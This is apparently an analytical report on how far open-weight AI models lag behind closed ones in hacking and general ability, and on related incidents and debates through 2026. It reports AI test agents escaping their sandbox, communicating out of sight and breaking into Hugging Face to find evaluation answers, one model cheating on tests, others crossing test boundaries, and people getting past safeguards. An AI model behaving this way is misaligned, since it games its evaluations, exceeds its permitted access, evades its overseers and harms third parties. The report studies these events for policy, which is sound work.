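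Kimi K3's average result is a little more than halfway to a successful attack, but an attacker needs only one complete run. If the true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts raise that to 90 percent. The true rate is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with rates from well under 1 percent to more than 40 percent.

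Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. The two agencies used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The most serious result on this benchmark is the ability to run any code on the target. The leading American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

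### Why the estimates differ

*Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, contains several more estimates. The table lists some of them alongside the others.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average over time | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
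| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |

Much of the variation in how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes from which skill is tested. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind in overall ability and four months behind in hacking. CAISI still rated its hacking well below that of the strongest closed American models, which had improved quickly since February.

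DeepSeek V4 Pro was even more uneven. In CAISI's tests, it scored 97 percent on one mathematics competition, where GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but 32 percent on a difficult set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. An index that gives more weight to mathematics will therefore show a shorter lag than one that gives more weight to hacking.

Results also depend on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models from two months earlier, while on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them were not public. A developer can choose tests that suit its model, and the questions in a public benchmark may have been in the model's training data. The eight-month figure is therefore more trustworthy for judging a release. But CAISI is a US government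 agency comparing Chinese models with American ones, so independent estimates are a useful check on its work.

Researchers must also decide which closed models to count. Raschka includes only publicly available models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026. The lag is longer if researchers count such a model from its limited release than if they count from the day the public could use something equally good.

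Because of these differences, the table does not show that the lag grew from three months in 2025 to six or seven in 2026. Only estimates made in the same way can be compared to find a trend, and two such pairs are available. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, while Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in general ability rose from three months to four. Open-weight models may have been catching up in hacking but not in general ability.

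### Did open weights match Mythos Preview on time?

An estimate of the lag is most useful if it predicts when the public will be able to download an ability that only closed models have. One test is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI judged it a step up from earlier models in a field already advancing quickly. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months holds, the public will be able to download a model with similar abilities between August 7 and November 7, 2026. The older estimate of six to ten months puts the date between October 7, 2026 and February 7, 2027.

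There was good reason to expect a longer wait. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. If that jump had put the model six months ahead of the earlier trend, for example, open-weight developers who kept to the trend would have needed six months on top of the usual lag, and would have caught up between February and May 2027.

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark about software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's later model Mythos 5. It also scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, well below the 76.2 percent that leading American models had averaged in July. GLM-5.3's scores are launch figures, and the experience with DeepSeek V4 Pro is a reason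 to discount them.

Anthropic researchers provided stronger evidence in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help, and wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi (2026) more cautiously called the result a near match.

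Anthropic sells closed models and may benefit if people see an open-weight competitor as dangerous. But it also had a commercial reason not to exaggerate how quickly a competitor had caught up. Even Lambert (2026), who had accused prominent critics of open weights of fearmongering, agreed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold.

Whether open-weight models have matched Mythos Preview on sustained attacks depends on how much reliability a match requires. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed it in July, before the predicted period began, but only once in ten attempts. In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers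 say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

Epoch AI's estimate also leaves it unclear whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from the estimate's publication in October gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared, but counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in August gives January or February, which would put it at the level of Mythos Preview's predecessors.

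The prediction of August to November was therefore roughly right for writing exploits, and the prediction based on the older lag was too late. For long attacks, the tests show that open-weight models can sometimes succeed, but not that they match Mythos Preview. One roughly correct prediction is not enough to establish that the lag will stay the same for the next model.

By then, the leading closed models could break into harder targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no route that its designers had left open on purpose. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI published this on December 1. If AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag also applies to this ability, an open-weight model should be able to do the same by about July 2027.

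### What the simulations omit

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company's network in several ways. Nobody is defending it, it has no defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route through the network, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access and told it to proceed.

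Active defenders would matter most against unreliable models such as Kimi K3, which failed nine times for each success. In a simulation a failed attempt costs only money, but in a real network it may alert someone who fixes the weakness before the next attempt. The estimate that at least one of 22 attempts would probably succeed assumes that nobody notices the failures.

Other omissions make the models look weaker than they might be in practice. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also tested them without human help, and could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. If it had lost track, a human hacker could supply the plan and leave the technical work to the model.

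A model can also earn points without showing the ability the test is meant to measure. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 had cheated in some of its other tests. Cheating inflates a benchmark score, but a willingness to ignore instructions is also a concern in a model that can break into computers.

Even a perfect test score would not show how dangerous a model is in a particular person's hands. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely fail to specify which attackers they mean, and proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, equipment, money and time. A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for a well-funded group that can rehearse on a copy of its target, but useless to an impatient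 amateur. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss specified some of these details, including the attacker's budget and expertise, which makes its result easier to interpret.

Zhang also quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This applies most strongly to open weights. OpenAI's failure to make gpt-oss reach High shows only what its best attempt in 2025 achieved, and the company cannot withdraw the model if someone else does better. Kimi K3's single complete run, however, shows that the model can do at least that much.

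### Time to prepare

AISI tracks the lag between closed and open-weight models partly because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can offer it to defenders first and monitor how everyone else uses it. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, attackers can use it without those controls, so defenders have roughly the length of the lag to find and fix their weaknesses. By AISI's figures, the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

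Anthropic relied on this argument when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of the public. The partners had a little over four months before Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 and found thousands of serious flaws in that time, but this protects only users who receive the fixes.

Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks in the meantime. It did so for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks only required a user to visit a malicious website. More time to search for flaws would not have helped the defenders, who had already fixed these ones and needed to deliver the fixes faster.

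Lambert pointed out that a working exploit is only part of an attack, since the hacker must also set up a website and wait for victims. This is a fair reason not to treat Epoch AI's result as a forecast of harm. But it is less reassuring than it would have been a few years ago, because the model can now write the browser exploit, which takes far more skill than building a website.

Supporters of open weights also object that a closed developer chooses which defenders get a head start. A hospital or small software project outside Anthropic's group may be unable to use such a model until somebody publishes one. Z.AI worked with Chinese universities and security companies to test GLM-5.3 in the field, and ChinaTechNews reported that they found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. Fasano and colleagues accepted that GLM-5.3 could help defenders, but they thought its weak safeguards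 had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do.

The argument about preparation time therefore supports delaying a release more than banning one. It also gives closed developers a reason to widen defenders' access during the delay, or earlier, while a model is still private. How long the delay should last depends on the danger. Four to seven months is enough to repair and update a lot of software, but rarely enough to develop a vaccine. AISI cautioned that its estimate applies only to hacking, so governments cannot assume they would have even that long to prepare for a new ability in biology.

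## Attack and defense in recorded incidents

Real incidents might show whether open weights help attackers or defenders more, because they involve people whom simulations leave out, including those who choose the targets, notice the intrusion and look for tools to fight it. In July 2026, supporters of openness found a case that seemed to support their argument. Closed models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and an open-weight model helped the company investigate.

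### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several closed models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that require a model to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The models ran as agents, programs that plan and act without waiting for instructions. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full hacking ability and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found ways to pass messages to one another, reached the internet and looked for the answers there.

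OpenAI's agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to their evaluation, and broke into its systems between July 9 and July 13. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation group METR later found that roughly 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents obtained some private data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they tampered with the public models it hosts. Many of them already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

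An AI-assisted monitoring system at Hugging Face detected the attack. The company then had to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first sent the records to closed models through their developers' services, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

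Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and did in hours what it said would usually take days. Because it ran the model on its own computers, the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, never left the company.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, and the next day the company traced it to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could have known sooner, because one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those findings were.

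### What each side took from it

Soni and Singh of Reuters reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, concluded that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones". The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *When guardrails go wrong*, called the case a clear example of open models making defense easier. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) thought that restrictions meant to make people safer might be making them less safe.

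David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, drew a different lesson, arguing that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His argument supports loosening the safeguards on closed models, which a developer can do without publishing any weights.

The US government had pushed for those safeguards. In June it used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's restrictions on hacking. Security specialists warned at the time that companies afraid of punishment might remove abilities that defenders relied on, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Hugging Face had a similar problem a month later.

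People wary of open weights could cite the same events. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and expected many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. A week after admitting responsibility, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its researchers from using it. No developer could have withdrawn a model this way after thousands of people had downloaded it.

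Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion than some of its admirers. It wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on closed models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate. Neither Delangue nor OpenAI is a neutral judge, since his business depends on open models and OpenAI's depends on closed ones.

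The case is good evidence that a defender may urgently need a model that it can run privately and that will not refuse its requests. It is much weaker evidence about the broader offense-defense balance. The attackers were closed models that nobody had told to attack Hugging Face, so the case is not evidence of how often criminals use open weights. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar regarded the case as a failure of containment more than a story about attackers. He added that Anthropic had since reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude crossed the boundary of its test environment.

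It is also unclear how much worse off Hugging Face would have been without GLM-5.2. The model sped up the investigation, but the monitoring system had already found the intrusion. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. If it had done so before the attack, refusals might not have been a problem, although Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive records to another company.

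Hugging Face was also an unusually well-equipped victim. One commenter on its disclosure asked whether small organizations without expensive hardware could do the same. Another replied that four small machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2, but a typical hospital or school would also need someone who knew how to use it, and its attackers could download the same model.

### Recorded misuse of closed and open-weight models

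Most of the detailed evidence about how criminals and spies use AI concerns closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out espionage attacks with little human involvement. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that criminals and political activists had since adopted the same method.

Anthropic disrupted several operations between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-speaking espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a third, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations, many connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14.

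Other closed models have attracted similar users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups linked to China and North Korea using Google's Gemini to look for software flaws. The 2025 edition reported that attackers were using AI-enabled malware in live operations.

The attackers in Anthropic's hacking cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found none using the stronger Fable or Mythos models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the UK government's short hacking tasks, so an attacker whom Anthropic bans could probably do some of the same work with a downloaded model, though perhaps less reliably over a long operation.

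There is less public evidence of state hackers using open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malicious software called LameHug in emails to government officials. The program used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write its commands. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that the software reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service. The attackers did not run the model themselves, and their use of the service left evidence for investigators to find.

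Anthropic found another case while investigating suspected weapons development. A developer in China who was using Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare also connected the software to a model running on a private network. Anthropic did not name that model, but it was probably open-weight, since companies with closed models seldom let customers run them privately. Anthropic knew about the model only because the developer was also using Claude.

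The evidence of harm from open weights is stronger outside hacking. The clearest example is the sexual images of children and nonconsenting adults that researchers traced to open-weight image models. Investigators could identify the source partly because the images circulate. A successful hacker leaves no such product behind and may leave no sign of which model they used.

### What investigators can see

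Anthropic and Google know about these cases because their customers' requests pass through their computers. They can compare requests over weeks, link accounts that belong to the same person and warn the victims. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see the requests of people who run it themselves.

| How the attacker uses the model | Who can see the requests | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
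| Closed model, through its developer's service | The developer, unless it has agreed not to keep them | The developer, though attackers often return with new accounts |
| Open-weight model, through a hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company, though the attacker can move to another |
| Open-weight model, on the attacker's own machines | The attacker | Nobody |

Investigators can sometimes infer that an attacker used AI even when they cannot identify the model. Google found a criminal group planning to exploit a previously unknown flaw and concluded from the style of the code that an AI model had helped write it. Google did not think the model was Gemini, but it did not identify which model was used.

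Hugging Face also could not tell whether its attacker was using a closed model or an open-weight one, even with more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI, which had its own records of the agents' activity, provided the answer. If a criminal had run a downloaded model in private, no company could have explained what had happened.

Counts of known cases are misleading. Suppose attackers carry out 100 operations with closed models and 100 with open-weight models. If investigators identify the model in 40 of the first group and four of the second, misuse of closed models will look ten times as common in the published record. The record would show the same ratio if attackers used closed models ten times as often and investigators identified both kinds equally well, so the counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

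Companies also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic chose the ones it considered most notable and novel. In the same report, it accuses Chinese competitors, including Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.2, of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that accusation, although the report also describes so much misuse of Claude that it does little to promote the product.

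Some evidence suggests that attackers preferred closed models. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys. Google found criminals building elaborate systems to get anonymous access to the best commercial models. It also found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model, relied on commercial ones whose safeguards it had bypassed. People seldom go to this much trouble for something they could replace with a free download. But attackers who were satisfied with open weights had no reason to steal keys, so this evidence has the same bias as the counts. It may also be going out of date, because most of it predates GLM-5.3.

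Closed developers can monitor their users, but only imperfectly. OpenAI missed warnings about agents in its own test environment, and an attacker using stolen keys can look like a legitimate customer. Still, closed developers can sometimes intervene when open-weight developers can't. Anthropic, for example, stopped some political influence campaigns before they had built an audience, because it could see people preparing the material.

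### Early access for chosen defenders

Developers can also give defenders a strong model without publishing it. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected partners through a program called Project Glasswing.

The approach suits widely used software because a few partners can fix it for everyone who installs the update. Restricting the model may also make it harder to copy. Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of trying to extract the abilities of its generally available models, but saw no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

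But someone must decide who counts as a defender, and in Glasswing that was Anthropic. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), the security researcher Graham Helton described Mythos as available only to organizations "hand-selected by Anthropic". He wrote it after Claude's new safeguards interfered with his own work. Anthropic had set up a separate verification program for security professionals, but such programs favor people who know about them, have time to apply and look respectable to the company.

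Expanding a trusted-access program would help more defenders but make the program harder to protect, because each new member gives attackers another possible way in. Anthropic found criminals trying to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside testers and trusted-access programs. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to get an unreleased version of Claude. Every attempt to reach that model failed.

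Early access works less well in an emergency, because nobody knows who the next victim will be. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's program only after the break-in. SANS, a security training organization, advised companies to have a tested model as a fallback rather than count on getting permission during an attack. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) warned that if governments cut American companies off from Chinese open-weight models, the harm might not become apparent until an incident was under way.

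Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst quoted by Soni and Singh, thought American developers should change who gets access instead of simply removing safeguards. If developers approved likely victims before an attack, that would remove much of the difficulty Hugging Face had with refusals. It would not help defenders that cannot send their records to an outside company, or that no developer will approve. Open weights help both kinds of defender, but they help attackers equally.

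### No biological attack to judge by

None of these incidents was a biological attack, but Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could contribute to weapons as well as to medicines or vaccines. It reported no attack and did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. It said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude had made worse.

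Two of them are nevertheless relevant to open weights. In one, a platform that served dozens of life scientists got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

In the other case, a researcher studying bird flu could not get past the filters on Anthropic's stronger models and spent weeks using weaker ones. Anthropic judged that this greatly limited the help the researcher received. The safeguards had this effect because the researcher settled for a weaker model. They would limit such help much less if an equally capable open-weight model were available, as the platform's rerouting suggests.

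*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026) still described the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether biological, chemical or digital, as a future event. The absence of a biological attack counts against the most alarming predictions about early open-weight models, but it is weak evidence about rare events. If the chance of such an attack were 5 percent a year, there would be about an 86 percent chance of three years without one.

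## What critics of openness said, 2015 to 2026

Few prominent critics of openness ever opposed all releases. Alexander accepted in 2015 that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved gradually, and Bostrom expected openness to help in the near term. Most later critics also tolerated the models of their day and objected to stronger ones that did not exist yet. Their statements mostly contradict the idea that critics first opposed releasing any powerful model and then, after years of trials, tests and incidents, came to accept releases below a capability threshold.

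Public statements are imperfect evidence of what people believe. Executives have products to sell, and campaigners may not mention aims they think they cannot achieve. Comparing what the same person said at different times helps a little, because a person's unchanged interests cannot explain a change in their view.

### Sutskever and OpenAI

On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, sent Elon Musk a link to Alexander's essay. Hassabis warned that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, responded to the essay by email the same day. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces his email in full.

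Sutskever summarized Alexander's argument fairly, as a warning that publication could help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He still favored sharing everything for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to his message.

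Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its leading researcher thought openness should end at some point. OpenAI (2024) published part of the email to show that Musk had agreed to this. The passage quoted in its statement stopped just before the remark about recruitment.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model. Sutskever told The Verge, in an interview that downes.ca quotes, "Flat out, we were wrong." He thought it made no sense to open-source AI that would eventually be extremely powerful, and expected everyone to see this within a few years.

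The 2016 email shows that he had planned for this shift all along. He was more moderate a few weeks later in a talk at Stanford, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He called open-sourcing "a great thing" for less capable models, but said that it would become obviously irresponsible at some level of ability. His example was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring technicians and running the experiments.

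The interviewer asked whether safety or money had led OpenAI to close its models. Sutskever answered that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that the field was in a "competitive phase". OpenAI's secrecy in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous its researchers thought the models were.

Sutskever's prediction about what everyone would soon find obvious has not come true. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, after he left, and signed a public defense of open weights in 2026.

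### The Senate hearing and the GovAI paper

In July 2023, the month Meta released Llama 2, Senator Richard Blumenthal questioned three witnesses about open models. His office summarized their answers in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the scaling of open-source models was going down "a very dangerous path", because a developer has no control over a model after releasing it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted the government to define which models needed careful evaluation before release, and to keep updating the definition. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that people who release models "ripe for misuse" might have to be liable for the consequences.

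These three policies are quite different, and none is a ban on open models. Amodei objected to where the growth of such models was leading. According to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he expected models to pose biological risks within two to three years. He also told the senators that regulation would be "a rubber stamp" unless somebody could measure the danger, which anticipates his 2026 position.

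Later that year, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), many of whom worked at GovAI, made the fullest early case for a threshold in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued that for some models likely to appear soon, the risks of publishing the weights might outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not publish such models, "at least not initially". They judged that existing models were arguably still below the threshold, and that even a model above it might become safe to publish once society was better prepared and safeguards had improved.

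They agreed that publishing ordinary open-source software usually helps defenders more than attackers, but they expected the balance to shift toward attackers as AI models became more capable. One reason was that attackers can disable a model's safeguards and perhaps add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning. Publication also shows attackers weaknesses that they would not easily have found. Defenders need a lot of time and money to study a model's flaws, often have no simple fix, and cannot make everyone who has built on the model adopt the fixes they do find.

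Seger and colleagues also considered whether developers could provide the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages, giving researchers and auditors special access, or letting the public take part in decisions about it. They admitted each alternative has shortcomings. They did not trust developers to adopt such practices voluntarily, so they wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, for example through licenses or liability law.

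The paper does not give a usable threshold. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that does well across many intellectual tasks, often as well as a person or better, but argues that only some of these models would be too dangerous to publish. A developer would still need tests to identify them, and hardly any such tests existed in 2023.

### Bengio and Hinton

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research behind modern AI, and both now warn that it could cause a catastrophe. Reporters often mention them together, but they have taken different positions on open weights.

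In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio wrote that publishing models was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety for the moment, because academics needed them for safety research and they did not seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He expected this to change, and thought elected governments, not company executives, should decide where to draw the line. As a lifelong supporter of open science, he found the question painful. But he asked readers whether they would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and suggested that the same answer might apply to the weights of a human-level AI.

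Bengio also answered Altman's 2015 argument that many good AIs would hold a few bad ones in check. He pointed out that an AI may not share its owner's good intentions, and that a majority of good AIs may not help if the attacker can choose a weapon that favors whoever strikes first. For example, someone could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, before defenders found a cure. Human armies have mostly avoided such weapons because of the risk of infecting their own side, but this would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

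Bengio took the risk of concentrated power seriously, but doubted that open weights would reduce it, since few organizations could afford to train the most advanced systems. He preferred requiring those organizations to share control with outsiders and give trusted researchers supervised access to their models.

Bengio's position barely changed from 2023 to 2025. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said open weights were "not a black and white thing" (Bengio, 2025). His own group used them. He repeated that nobody could keep a dangerous open model away from malicious people, but said no such model had been released yet. He later helped write *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which is about finding ways to make open weights safer.

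Hinton came much closer to rejecting openness outright. At a conference in Toronto in February 2024, he compared open-sourcing big models to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics store. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reported that he urged regulators to close off large language models. Six months later he called Meta's releases "crazy" (Buntz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*). He reasoned that hardly any criminals could afford to train a large model, which can cost more than $100 million, but once someone publishes the weights, they only have to pay for fine-tuning.

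Hinton limited his objection to big models, but he applied it to models people were already downloading, whereas Bengio, like Seger and colleagues, was worried about later ones. The trials of that period suggest he drew the line too early, at least for biology.

It is unclear whether Hinton has changed his mind. In August 2026 he was still arguing that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time, according to *“AI教父”拉响警报* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社. In November he called for compulsory safety tests of leading models, independent evaluations and common international standards. The Chinese summary of that interview, 快科技's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026), does not mention open weights. Someone can want every model tested and still want the largest ones kept closed, so his call for tests is not good evidence that he now favours a threshold.

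### Critics who would stop the models themselves

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superhuman AI for decades, opposes building it at all. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research. They write that the agreement "halts dangerous AI capabilities advancement while preserving access to current, safe AI applications", but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

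A ban on training models above a certain size would also prevent anyone from publishing their weights, so MIRI's position comes closest to "never release" for future models, though it is equally strict about closed ones. The group does not seem to treat open weights as a separate issue. Its Technical Governance Team's blog lists 19 items from March 2025 to September 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions open weights.

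In August 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety organizations had stayed quietly neutral about open weights. He said a few had proposed policies that would make open-weight models impossible, but they treated this as a side effect, not the goal. Alexander described himself as neutral too, which is the clearest change of position by any of the early critics.

His main reason was timing. He thought the public refuses to prepare for disasters but reacts strongly once one has begun, and that campaigners should therefore save their effort for dangers that give no early warning. An AI planning to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for a first attack would be a mistake. Criminals using open weights for hacking, however, would do visible damage long before they brought down the internet, and governments would then step in.

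Alexander applied the same reasoning to biological weapons, with less confidence. Most terrorists who attempt biological attacks fail, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He expected AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and thought that even a small AI-assisted attack would frighten governments into a ban.

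Alexander acknowledged that attempts may be so rare, and AI may improve so quickly, that no small attack happens first. If there were one attempt every five years on average, and AI took a year to pass from the weaker level to the stronger, the chance of any attempt in that year would be only about 18 percent. He answered that AI would also make attempts more frequent. A more serious problem is that a ban after the first attack would not remove copies already downloaded. His approach works better for hacking, where defenders can at least repair the flaws, than for biology.

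Alexander still doubted that open weights could last. He had stopped opposing them, though without adopting a threshold, partly because he had come to value them more. He thought they might determine whether people own their AI or only use it on a company's terms. He also thought supporters deserved a chance to show that defense could work.

Other people who worry about AI have left open weights out of their forecasts. A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, complained that Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* never mentioned open models in nearly 20,000 words. The writer had earlier made the same complaint to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo replied that by the time a minor laboratory published a dangerous model, perhaps in 2028, governments and companies would have far stronger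 AIs that could find and stop terrorists who used it.

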